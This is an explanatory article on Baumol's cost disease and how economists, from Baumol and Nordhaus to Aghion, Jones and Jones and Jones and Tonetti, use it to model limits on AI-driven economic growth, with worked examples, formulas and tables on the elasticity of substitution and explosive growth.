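# Baumol's string quartet and cost disease as a limit on AI-driven growth

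## The string quartet and the theory of cost disease

Cost disease is the rise in the relative cost of work whose productivity grows slowly. The cost rises because wages for that work must keep up with wages elsewhere. Productivity here usually means output per hour of labor. Schooling is a standard example. Teaching a class of ten-year-olds takes about as much of a teacher's time as it did two generations ago, while building a car takes far less labor, so schooling has become more expensive relative to cars.

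William Baumol and William Bowen, economists at Princeton, developed the idea of cost disease in the mid-1960s to explain why orchestras and theaters kept losing money. Baumol turned it into a theory of economic growth in 1967. Economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) now use that theory to ask how fast an economy can grow when machines make some work far cheaper while other, equally necessary work improves slowly.

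### Schubert, Beethoven and the deficits of the performing arts

Baumol and Bowen first published the argument in a 1965 article on the economic problems of the performing arts. They wanted to know whether performing companies were short of money because of historical accident, bad management or something fundamental in the economic order. Their book, *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma*, followed in 1966. *Time* reported the week after publication that the American performing arts, excluding Broadway, had a deficit of about $25 million, which was growing by 6 to 8 percent a year. Baumol and Bowen concluded that the main cause was the technology of live performance, and that bungling managers, overpaid stars and overstaffing by stage unions were peripheral causes.

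The famous quartet is by Schubert. In a passage from their 1966 book, reprinted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, Baumol and Bowen observed that nobody had managed to perform a 45-minute Schubert quartet with much less than three man-hours of effort (four players for three quarters of an hour each). The 1965 article, quoted in the Naked Keynesianism blog post *Baumol's cost disease and healthcare* (2013), also mentions Schubert and describes the violinist's output per man-hour as "relatively fixed". *Time* replaced the Schubert with Beethoven's Quartet No. 14, and Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* later attributed a Beethoven example to Baumol and Bowen themselves. Baumol also varied the example. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), he used a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half man-hours to perform.

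Baumol and Bowen (1966), in *Performing Arts*, put productivity growth in the whole economy at roughly 2 percent a year over the previous half-century. If a car plant keeps to that pace, its workers produce 2 percent more per hour each year, so the firm can pay them 2 percent more without raising the labor cost of a car. An orchestra has to raise salaries too, because if it froze them, good players would eventually choose better-paid careers. But the quartet still takes three hours of labor, so the entire raise adds to the cost of the concert. After 35 years, the concert costs twice as much relative to the car, even though nobody in the orchestra has become lazier or managed anything badly.

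Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, illustrate cost disease by comparing the labor cost of performing Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14 in 1826 and 2010. The piece takes four players 40 minutes, or 2.66 hours of labor. The average American production worker earned $1.14 an hour in 1826 and $26.44 in 2010, adjusted for inflation. At those wages, the labor cost of one performance rose from $3.02 to $70.33, about 23 times as much. Using musicians' wages instead would change the dollar amounts more than the ratio. Because the performance takes the same number of hours at both dates, the increase equals the growth in real wages, which came from higher productivity on farms and in factories.

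Baumol's argument requires only that wages in different trades not drift apart forever, and wages in one trade can have little effect on those in another for decades. Helland and Tabarrok find that the real incomes of American physicians tripled between 1960 and 2016, while those of barbers and bus drivers hardly moved.

Baumol explained why some work stays slow by distinguishing two roles that labor plays. Someone who buys an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how much labor went into it, so engineers can keep reducing that labor without buyers objecting. In teaching or live music, the buyer is paying for the labor itself. Parents judge a school partly by class size, and an audience would notice if a quintet tried to finish early. Baumol called the distinction a difference of degree and conceded that recordings and broadcasts were close substitutes for the concert hall.

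Prices since 1950 fit the theory fairly well. Helland and Tabarrok calculate that by 2016 the real price of American consumer goods had fallen to 53 percent of its 1950 level, while that of services had risen to 157 percent, so services nearly tripled in price relative to goods. Cars show both trends, since a new car costs half what it did in 1950 while repairs cost three quarters more.

### Baumol's growth result

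In the 1967 paper Baumol divided the economy into two sectors that use nothing but labor. An hour of work in the first always yields the same output. In the second, output per hour grows at a constant rate r. If L₁ and L₂ stand for the labor in each sector, and a and b are constants, then output at time t is

Y₁ = a·L₁ and Y₂ = b·L₂·e^(rt).

Both sectors pay the same wage, and the cost of one unit in each is that wage divided by output per hour. The ratio of the slow good's cost to the fast good's is (b/a)·e^(rt), which rises without limit. Baumol also assumed that wages keep pace with productivity in the fast sector, but the ratio does not depend on this assumption because the wage cancels out.

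The effect on the economy then depends on how buyers respond to the change in relative prices, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When the price of one good rises by 1 percent relative to another, buyers reduce the quantity they buy of it, relative to the other, by σ percent. If σ is one, each good's cost share, meaning its share of total spending, stays the same. If σ is above one, the good that is becoming relatively more expensive loses share. If σ is below one, buyers cut back by less than the price rises, so they spend a growing share of their money on that good. If σ is zero, they buy the two goods in fixed proportions whatever the price, as with left and right shoes.

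Baumol worked through two of these cases without using the term. In the first, cost shares are constant (σ = 1), and the slow sector's output falls toward zero relative to the fast sector's. He had in mind fine pottery, stately houses and the theater, which he expected to disappear or survive only as luxuries. That is slightly more pessimistic than the algebra implies. Constant cost shares leave each sector's share of the labor force unchanged, so the number of concerts does not fall, even though it becomes tiny relative to the number of cars.

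In the second case society keeps the two outputs in a fixed ratio, perhaps through subsidy or perhaps because people will not do without schools and hospitals at any price. This is σ = 0. Labor now drains steadily into the slow sector, and the growth rate of the whole economy is

r / (1 + K·e^(rt)),

where K is the number of slow-sector workers per fast-sector worker at the start. As time passes the denominator grows without limit, and growth falls toward zero even though productivity in the fast sector never stops rising at rate r.

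Suppose 100 workers produce shirts and lessons, each worker can make one unit of either, and people want equal amounts of both. At first, 50 workers make shirts and 50 teach. Then output per shirt worker doubles. The 50 shirt workers could now make 100 shirts, but people want only as many shirts as lessons, so some of these workers become teachers until there are 66.7 shirts and 66.7 lessons. The table shows four such doublings.

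| Shirts per worker | Workers making shirts | Workers giving lessons | Output of each good | Rise from the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33% |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| 8 | 11.1 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 11% |
| 16 | 5.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 6% |

Output of each good can never exceed 100, because there are 100 workers and each lesson requires one. Even if shirts took no labor to make, the economy would only double in size.

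The general rule behind the table is that aggregate growth equals the average of the sectors' growth rates, weighted by their cost shares:

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂.

The weights come from valuing each change in output at current prices. If a good accounts for 6 percent of spending, a 10 percent rise in its output adds 0.6 percent to the total. Moving workers between sectors doesn't change the sum if both sectors pay the same wage, so g₁ and g₂ can also stand for productivity growth. In the example all costs are wages, so the cost share of shirts is the fraction of workers who make them. That share falls from a half to 6 percent, which is why the fourth doubling adds so much less to total output than the first. Baumol's growth formula is the same rule, with 1/(1 + K·e^(rt)) as the fast sector's share.

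Growth falls to zero in Baumol's model only because he assumed that productivity in the slow sector doesn't grow. If it grows by half a percent a year, the economy's growth rate falls toward half a percent. The long-run growth rate therefore depends on how fast productivity grows in the slowest-improving essential work, whatever happens in the rest of the economy.

### Nordhaus's test on American industries

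Prices of cars and car repairs are only suggestive evidence that slow productivity growth has these effects across an economy. Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, examined 67 US industries from 1948 to 2001 using a consistent set of accounts. He listed six "diseases" that might follow from slow productivity growth: rising relative prices, lagging real output, a changing share of spending, effects on employment, effects on wages and profits, and slower aggregate growth.

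He tested for them on all 67 industries, on 14 broad groups, and on 28 industries whose output is relatively well measured. He included the 28 because measurement error alone can make an industry look both expensive and stagnant. If statisticians overstate the rise in its prices, they understate its output and productivity. Nordhaus also varied the period. In some estimates he compared four periods of one to two decades each, in one he treated the whole half-century as a single cross-section, and in another he used only 1977–2000, when the data were probably better. He measured productivity both per hour of labor and per combined unit of labor and capital.

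Industries with slow productivity growth clearly had rising relative prices and falling relative real output. Outside manufacturing, industries with fast productivity growth tended to add hours and jobs more slowly. The slow industries' rising share of the economy lowered overall productivity growth, as the 1967 model implies. Nordhaus considered the hypothesis about prices "definitely confirmed by the data", a verdict Baumol later quoted in Policy Options.

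These results also suggest that σ lies between zero and one. The slow industries' output fell relative to that of other industries, so Americans were not holding to fixed proportions, and Baumol's second case is too strict. Yet the slow industries took a growing share of spending, as they would if σ were below one. That share may also have grown because richer people want more medicine and schooling. Helland and Tabarrok think this shift in demand has added to the effect of prices, but industry totals of this kind cannot separate the two.

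### Whether a richer society can pay

In his 1967 paper, Baumol predicted that municipal budgets would climb inexorably and that amateurs would take over the professional arts, a picture he called "bleak". He later changed his emphasis and credited the economist Joan Robinson, who had sent him a handwritten note about the theory. Robinson pointed out that if productivity is rising everywhere, even slowly in some places, then every service takes less human labor than it used to, and labor is the real cost. Baumol concluded that society can always afford the services whose prices alarm people.

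Baumol's own example, in *Policy Options*, is health care, which on recent trends would rise from 15 percent of the average person's income in 2005 to 62 percent by 2105. But if income per person grows by 2 percent a year, it will be about 7.2 times as large after a century, and the 38 percent left after health care will buy roughly three times as much as the 85 percent left in 2005. In *The Arts in the "New Economy"*, Baumol (2006) applied the same reasoning to concerts and plays, and attributed the belief that society must cut back on them to "a sort of money illusion".

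The example of lessons and shirts supports him, even under harsher assumptions than Robinson's. Teaching did not improve at all in that example, yet the number of lessons rose from 50 to 94 because better shirt-making freed people to teach. Helland and Tabarrok say the quartet has become costlier but no less affordable, so they prefer "Baumol effect" to "cost disease".

This is a claim about society as a whole. An orchestra or a city whose revenue does not rise with wages can still go broke, and Baumol expected that governments would have to channel some of the money, which is politically difficult. The claim is also consistent with the growth result, since people can have more of everything each year even if each year's gain is smaller than the last.

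Coey (2025) extends the optimistic reading to AI. If cost disease drives measured growth toward zero, Coey argues, it does so because the fast sector's output has become so plentiful that its price and its share of spending collapse. People still have all of that output. Coey therefore thinks economists should ask which sectors AI will change and how much those sectors matter to people, and considers the question of whether aggregate growth stagnates mostly a distraction.

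Part of this is plainly right. A growth rate measures only the most recent change in output, so an economy that has become very rich can still grow by almost nothing each year. How rich it can become is a separate question that depends on σ. Coey's first example, an economy of houses and code in fixed proportions, ends with exactly twice its initial output, as the economy of shirts and lessons did.

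For other values, suppose again that the slow good starts with half of all spending and never improves, and that σ is constant and below one. If productivity in the fast good rises by a factor A, real income rises by a factor of

(½ + ½·A^(σ−1))^(−1/(1−σ)).

As A grows, the second term inside the bracket shrinks to nothing, and the total gain can never exceed 2^(1/(1−σ)).

| σ | Gain in real income when A = 1,000 | Largest possible gain |
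|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 10.4 times | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 17.6 times | 1,024 times |

At σ = 0.5, unlimited productivity in half of the economy makes people four times as well off, about the same gain as 70 years of ordinary 2 percent growth. That is a large gain, but well short of what Coey's phrase "incredible abundance" suggests. The maximum gain is much smaller if the slow good starts with a larger share of spending. With a starting share of 80 percent, people can become at most 1.6 times as well off at σ = 0.5 and 9.3 times at σ = 0.9.

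Gains that GDP fails to measure cannot explain the missing abundance in this setting either. Coey concedes in a footnote that growth rates, added up over time, track living standards when preferences are homothetic, meaning that people at every income divide their spending the same way if they face the same prices. A constant σ, as in the table, satisfies that condition. Coey also notes that growth need not fade if statisticians value output at fixed prices, but such an index keeps valuing each new unit of code at a price that buyers stopped paying long ago.

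So Coey's claim needs a further assumption. A σ close to one would be enough, but then the slowdown comes late. At σ = 0.9, the fast good still accounts for a third of all spending after a thousandfold improvement, and growth is still far from zero. If tastes change with income, summed growth would also fail to match the welfare gain, but it could overstate or understate it. The remaining possibility is that GDP misses much of the gain, because statisticians struggle to value better quality and new goods. Coey's best example, artificial lighting, is of this last kind. Nordhaus had earlier found enormous improvements in lighting that mostly never showed up in GDP.

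## The model of Aghion, Jones and Jones

Baumol's theory is about whole sectors, such as car-making and teaching, but machines usually take over work in smaller pieces. Software may read a hospital's scans while nurses still wash and lift the patients. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which appeared as a book chapter in 2019, Aghion, Jones and Jones rebuilt the theory around these pieces, which they called tasks. They treated AI as the latest stage of an automation that began with spinning machines and steam engines, so that they could use historical evidence to constrain the model.

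### The puzzle of stable growth

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why only highly productive countries adopt some labor-saving machines. Aghion and colleagues started from a simplified version of his model. Production requires many tasks, people do some of them and machines do the rest, and σ between tasks is one. Total output is then

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α).

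Here K is capital, L is labor and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance. It also equals the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital. In the long run, output per worker grows at the rate g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of A. This rate exceeds g because people invest part of any extra output in more machines, which raise output again.

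Suppose technology improves by 1 percent a year. If machines do a third of the tasks, output per worker grows by 1.5 percent a year. If they do two thirds, it grows by 3 percent, and the capital share doubles. Yet growth and the capital share in the United States were both roughly stable for most of the twentieth century, even as machines took over much of farming and manufacturing.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had already proposed one answer, that people invent new tasks for workers about as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues looked to Baumol for another. In Zeira's model the capital share keeps rising because σ is one. With σ below one, automated tasks account for a smaller share of spending as they get cheaper.

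### Tasks as weak links

Aghion and colleagues therefore wrote output as

Y = A·[∫₀¹ X_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

X_i is the amount of task i that the economy performs, and the integral adds up all tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. Because σ is below one, ρ is negative, so a task that the economy performs very little of makes the sum large, and the outer exponent turns a large sum into a small output. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the economy performs half the tasks at level 1 and the other half at level 100, output is only about 2. Aghion and colleagues call this a "weak link" production function. The printed chapter has ρ above zero at this point, which would make tasks easy to replace, but Charles Jones marks this as a misprint in his corrected copy.

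One unit of labor does one unit of any task. After automation, one unit of capital can do it instead. If β is the fraction of tasks that machines do, and both capital and labor spread evenly over their own tasks, each automated task gets K/β units of capital and every other task gets L/(1−β) units of labor. Output becomes

Y = A·[β·(K/β)^ρ + (1−β)·(L/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Dividing the income of capital by that of labor gives

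capital share / labor share = (β/(1−β))^(1/σ) · (K/L)^(−(1−σ)/σ).

Automating more tasks raises β and with it the capital share, as in Zeira's model, but adding machines raises K/L, which has a negative exponent, so the capital share falls. The second effect is cost disease again. More machines make automated output cheaper, and the tasks that people still do are the slow sector.

The table works through an economy of 100 workers with σ = 0.5 and A = 1.

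| Fraction of tasks automated | Machines | Output | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 400 | 320 | 20% |
| 1/2 | 1,600 | 376 | 6% |
| 2/3 | 400 | 450 | 50% |
| 2/3 | 1,600 | 720 | 20% |

Quadrupling the machines without further automation raises output by only 18 percent, because the tasks still done by workers limit output. Automating more tasks with the same machines raises output by 41 percent and the capital share to one half. Both changes together more than double output and leave the capital share unchanged.

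So automation can advance a long way without changing how income divides between capital and labor, but the model doesn't guarantee this. The result depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, and Aghion and colleagues admit that economists don't know enough to specify this relationship. They chose paths for β and calculated the results.

### Steady growth with almost everything automated

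In their main simulation, people do every task at the start, and each year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. Automation approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. Growth nevertheless settles at a steady rate. Capital's share of income rises from zero to about one third, leaving about two thirds for labor.

Growth continues because a fixed number of workers concentrates on ever fewer tasks. Labor per remaining task, L/(1−β), rises exponentially, which affects output in the same way as making every worker more productive. If machines take over a fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year, effective labor grows at the rate θ/(1−σ). With σ at 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year yields 2 percent annual growth. Machines would then do 63 percent of all tasks after a century and more than 99 percent after five centuries.

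By that time the entire workforce would be doing less than 1 percent of the tasks but still earning most of the income, because those tasks are essential and everything else has become cheap. If people invest 20 percent of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, the capital share in this example levels off at 35 percent.

Philip Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, considers this a brilliant result. He was surprised that a reasonable account of past automation also allows machines to take over nearly all work without any break in growth. He sees it as a powerful argument that AI will bring "more of the same" for the foreseeable future.

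The argument depends on some demanding assumptions. One is that automation is the only kind of technical progress, so machines take over new tasks but never get better at old ones. Aghion and colleagues call this too extreme, since farmers went from the plow to the tractor to the combine harvester. When they also let technology improve by 2 percent a year, and timed automation to hold the capital share constant, growth kept accelerating for as long as automation continued. Automation must also not get too far ahead of investment, or the capital share goes to 100 percent.

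Seth Benzell, another reviewer in The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, objects to the constant saving rate. In his models, young workers save from their wages and retired people spend. Automation that moves income from wages to capital can then reduce investment, sometimes by enough to leave later generations poorer.

Data on robots neither confirm nor refute the model. Aghion and colleagues compared American industries between 2004 and 2014 and found little correlation between an industry's purchases of robots and the change in its capital share. Two opposing forces could produce that pattern, and Trammell treats it as evidence for the model. But robots were still a small part of most industries' equipment, and market power and unions also affect capital shares.

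### Automating research

So far technology either stands still or improves at a given rate. Aghion and colleagues next applied the weak-link function to research, which also consists of many tasks, such as running experiments, analyzing data and ordering supplies. To isolate the effect, they assumed that goods production uses only labor and ideas. The flow of new ideas is

Ȧ = A^φ · (research effort),

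where research effort combines the tasks of researchers and machines in the same way as before. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is one, a constant research effort keeps technology growing at a constant rate. If φ is lower, the same effort yields slower and slower growth.

If machines take over half of all research tasks and automation then stops, researchers still have to do the other half, however many computers the laboratories buy. With σ at 0.5, total research effort can rise at most fourfold, the same maximum as in the earlier example, where half of the economy had unlimited productivity. Growth does not become explosive whether φ is below one or exactly one. If φ is below one, the world gets a burst of new ideas and a permanently higher income, but the growth rate eventually returns to what it was. If φ is exactly one, growth is permanently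 faster.

Continuing automation has a larger effect. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, technology grows in the long run at the rate

(growth of effective labor per researcher + growth in the number of researchers) / (1−φ).

Before automation, only the number of researchers mattered, so growth required a rising population. With automation, a fixed number of researchers can sustain growth because they concentrate on fewer tasks each year. But in slides on the paper, Aghion and colleagues note that automation comes from outside the model at "just the right rate". Trammell calls the discussion incomplete for this reason, since research automation must itself come from technological progress. He adds that modelling it that way makes growth explode for some parameter values.

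### When growth explodes

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosive growth. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Infinite output is physically impossible, but Trammell says that eternal exponential growth presumably is too. On his reading, the classification shows under what conditions AI should speed up growth, and how dramatically.

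Full automation of goods production leads to Type I. When machines can do every task, labor no longer holds output back and Y = A·K. If people invest a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of machines wears out each year, output grows at the rate

g + s·A − δ.

Suppose s is 20 percent, δ is 5 percent and g is 1 percent. If a machine produces half its own value each year (A = 0.5), the economy grows by 6 percent a year. When technology doubles, growth rises to 16 percent, and when it doubles again, to 36 percent. Saving could fall as growth accelerates, as Benzell's objection suggests, but Trammell and Korinek (2023) calculate in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that for investors with ordinary preferences it could not fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

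Full automation of research can lead to Type II even if making goods still takes people. More ideas raise output, and some of that output becomes research machines, which produce more ideas. Technology, A, then grows roughly according to Ȧ = A^(1+φ), which explodes if φ is above zero. If φ is 0.5 and technology at first grows by 2 percent a year, the first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the previous one, so infinitely many doublings take a total of about 100 years.

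This route therefore depends on whether φ is above zero, and the evidence is unfavorable. Trammell and Korinek cite an economy-wide estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that corresponds to a φ of about −2. At that value, automating research alone would not sustain even exponential growth with a constant population. Estimates for computer chips and software are more favorable.

Partial automation can also cause a Type II explosion, but only if σ is at least one. With σ above one, machines can replace people well enough that ordinary investment makes growth explode without any further automation. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to regard σ below one as the natural case. With σ equal to one there is a threshold. Let α be the fraction of goods tasks that machines do, b the fraction of research tasks that they do, and η the percentage by which 1 percent more ideas raises output.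 Growth explodes if

[η/(1−α)] · [b/(1−φ)] > 1.

The first bracket is the long-run percentage increase in capital from 1 percent more ideas, and the second is the long-run percentage increase in ideas from 1 percent more capital. If their product exceeds one, each round of feedback adds more than the last. With η at one and φ at −2, machines would have to do more than three quarters of the tasks in both goods and research for this to happen. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports a threshold of only 13 percent from a 2026 model, which also assumes that σ is one.

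The threshold in this condition is correct, but the published proof contains an error. Its last line combines several powers of A into one, but their exponents do not add up to the exponent in the result. Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof. Charles Jones (2026) published a shorter one by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*.

With σ below one, there is no such threshold. Even if machines could do 99 percent of the tasks, the last 1 percent would still prevent explosive growth.

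### Three limits

Aghion and colleagues list three obstacles to explosive growth. The most familiar is that machines may never learn to do some essential task. Growth could still be faster than today, but workers would remain the scarce input. In an appendix, they describe a case in which growth falls. Each invention requires a step that machines can do, followed by one that only people can do. As machines speed up their step, new inventions displace old ones so quickly that nobody can profit from the human step, and research stops.

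A different obstacle is that ideas may become harder to find, which means a low φ. One possible reason is that each generation of researchers must learn more before reaching the frontier. AI might remove that burden, since it can absorb far more existing knowledge. Another possible reason is that people discover the easy ideas first. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing, where AI may improve the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond".

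Trammell points out that this obstacle has limits under the chapter's mathematics. As machines take over all goods production, α approaches one and the first bracket of the threshold grows without limit. Full automation of both goods and research therefore gives a Type II explosion, no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell thinks this could have been the paper's main result, though the chapter does not quite state it.

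The last obstacle is an essential task that barely improves, which limits growth even if machines do every task and a superintelligence directs them. Here Aghion and colleagues give each task its own productivity and contrast computing with power generation. Colossus, a British codebreaking computer of 1943, performed about 500,000 operations a second. Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer, reached 90 quadrillion in 2016, about 10^11 times as many.

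Power plants have become only modestly more efficient over the same period. Carnot's theorem in thermodynamics limits the fraction of heat that any engine, however well designed, can turn into work. A plant that already converts 40 percent of its heat cannot improve by a factor of 2.5, because that would require converting all of it, which the theorem rules out.

Aghion and colleagues cite computing as a reason for caution, because economic growth did not accelerate even as computers improved greatly. That history fits the weak-link model, but it does not show which limit held growth back. For most of the period, computers could do only a narrow range of tasks, so growth may have stayed slow because people still had to do the rest.

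In a fully automated economy, slow-improving tasks limit growth less than the contrast with computing suggests. If half of all tasks never improve, output per machine can again rise at most fourfold with σ at 0.5. But machines can still build more machines, including more power plants, so output can keep growing quickly even if no plant ever becomes more efficient. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that growth could accelerate if the slow tasks improve somewhat. A firmer ceiling on output requires an essential input that machines cannot make more of, such as land or minerals. Trammell and Korinek agree that such an input would eventually stop growth. But natural resources now account for less than 5 percent of income, and the two economists do not expect such a limit to bind in the foreseeable future.

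## How much weak links slow growth

Aghion and colleagues assumed a pace of automation in their model rather than measuring it. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) tried to measure it for the United States since 1950 and used the results to project growth over the coming decades. Charles Jones also co-wrote the Aghion paper. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* is still a draft, and its numbers changed during 2026. The March 29 draft puts σ at 0.3, while Bayesian Investor's July blog post, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), gives it as 0.2.

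### Evidence that σ is low

No statistics measure how readily one task replaces another, so the evidence for σ is indirect. Economists have often estimated how readily firms replace labor with capital when wages rise. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of such studies with a preferred estimate of 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and of 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates combine two responses to higher wages. A firm can do relatively less of the work that people perform, which is the response σ measures, and it can also hand some of that work to machines. The second response raises the estimates, so σ itself should be lower.

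That makes a σ below one very likely, but with a ceiling of 0.7, it could still be much higher than 0.3. The gains from AI depend heavily on the value of σ.

The other evidence is the share of American private-business income that goes to information technology. It rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but since 2000 it has fallen to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew rapidly. Jones and Tonetti consider this exactly what we should expect if σ is below one, because the price of computing fell faster than businesses increased their use of it.

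But the fall from 4.3 to 3.0 percent is too small to show that σ is as low as 0.3. As a rough calculation, suppose that computers do a fixed set of tasks and that their output rises tenfold relative to GDP. With σ at 0.3, their share of income would fall by a factor of more than 200. The actual fall would imply a σ close to 0.9. A low σ fits the data only if computers were also taking over many new tasks, which raised their share again. They probably were, so σ can't be estimated from the computer data without a separate measure of automation.

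### What infinitely good machines would add

Suppose that AI does some tasks infinitely well and everything else stays the same. In the weak-link production function, the cost share of a group of tasks is

s = α·(Y_s/Y)^((σ−1)/σ),

where Y_s is the output of those tasks, Y is total output and α is a fixed weight. The shares of all the groups add up to one. When Y_s becomes infinite, its term drops to zero, because the exponent is negative. Only the other tasks still limit output, and their term was 1 − s of the total. Hence

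(Y_new/Y)^((σ−1)/σ) = 1 − s, or Y_new/Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

For a small share, the gain is roughly s·σ/(1−σ). At σ = 0.5 it equals the share itself.

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. They assume it makes up half of labor's two-thirds share of GDP, or one third of GDP. The table shows the gain in GDP in each case, and its last column adds a case they do not calculate.

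| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | Cognitive work, if displaced workers move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% | 406% |

At σ = 0.3, a world with infinitely good software is less than 1 percent richer, and one with infinitely good cognitive work is 19 percent richer. (The March draft prints 18 percent, apparently a rounding slip.)

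These figures hold the output of all other tasks fixed. If AI did all cognitive work, millions of accountants and programmers would be free to do other work, but the formula leaves out whatever they would produce. The last column assumes that they move to the remaining tasks and are as productive there as the people who already do them. The inputs to those tasks then grow by a factor of 1/(1−s). This raises total output by an additional factor of 1/(1−s), so the exponent becomes 1/(1−σ). The same exponent applied in the example of shirts and lessons, where the shirt workers became teachers.

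At σ = 0.3, this assumption raises the gain from 19 to 78 percent. The lower figure is the better guide to the first years, because workers can't immediately do jobs they haven't trained for. Over a generation, as young people choose different trades, the economy should move toward the higher figure. Neither figure includes any further gain from using the extra income to build more machines.

Charles Jones has since used a similar example in a journal article. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the article puts the gain from replacing all cognitive labor at 19 percent, but assumes such labor makes up half of all inputs. Those numbers fit the formula if σ is 0.2. If the displaced workers were equally productive elsewhere, the gain would be 138 percent.

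### Automation since 1950

All of these examples fix the set of tasks that machines do. Historically the set has kept growing, and Jones and Tonetti wanted to know how much that mattered. They split productivity growth, here the growth of output per combined unit of labor and capital, into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + s_K·(m − h).

In this equation, m is the rate at which machines improve at the tasks they do, h is the rate at which people improve at theirs, and s_K is the capital share. The baseline consists of h and any growth from other sources, such as better products. Automating a task adds nothing at the moment of the switch, because a firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving at a task where a person would hardly have improved.

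Jones and Tonetti calculate the baseline from the effectiveness of each unit of labor, which grew by 2.3 percent a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023. Automation raises this measure by concentrating workers on fewer tasks, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues. If machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the measure grows by 1.7/(1−0.3), or about 2.4 percent, which leaves a baseline of roughly −0.1 percent. Since total productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, essentially all of the growth must have come from machines, which must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

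Jones and Tonetti then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950, when machines did about a third of all tasks, but that those machines had kept improving just as fast. In this scenario, cost disease pushes the capital share almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual 42 percent, because machine work becomes so cheap. Further improvements in machines then barely raise total output, and at least 87 percent of productivity growth disappears. In a similar exercise for individual industries, with automation stopping in 1987, the loss ranges from 20 percent in computers to 57 percent in motor vehicles.

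Other versions give different estimates of automation's contribution. In January, Jones and Tonetti found that freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all productivity growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation.

The weak point is the 1.7 percent, which no statistical agency measures. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By its estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They asked for tasks that people already performed in 1950, so the estimates leave out kinds of work that appeared later. In the January draft, they warned that these estimates were the key "weak link" in their results.

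The 87 percent figure is only as reliable as the estimated rates behind it, which rest on ChatGPT's account of the past 75 years of work. Halving those rates raises the baseline from −0.1 to 1.1 percent a year, which by itself explains nearly all of the measured growth. Machines then need to have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti leave the growth lost in this case blank in their table, but with so small an advantage for machines, their method would give a loss of less than 0.05 percentage points a year, compared with 1.0 in the main result. Changing σ matters less. Even at 0.1, freezing automation removes at least 57 percent of growth.

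### Two simulations of the future

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, automation leads to more automation. People spend part of output on research, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. The projections also assume that ideas get harder to find (φ = −2). People improve at their own tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a rate Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

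In the first scenario, called the continuation case here, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as the accounting suggests they have since 1950. In the second, the computer case, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti run both cases under three assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually do all of them, people always keep 3 percent, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it.

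In the March draft's continuation case, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent in 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether machines can eventually do the last tasks makes no visible difference for about 75 years. Eventually, growth explodes if machines can do everything, and falls toward 0.5 percent a year if people always keep some essential tasks.

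Growth is much faster in the computer case. It reaches 9.6 percent in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. When Charles Jones (2026) presented *A.I. and Our Economic Future* on May 1, the model's growth rate in this case was 13.0 percent, a figure that Bayesian Investor dates to 2040. A lower σ should slow growth in the model, so other inputs must have changed too. In the continuation case, the growth rates marked on the May slides are each only a tenth of a percentage point higher than in March.

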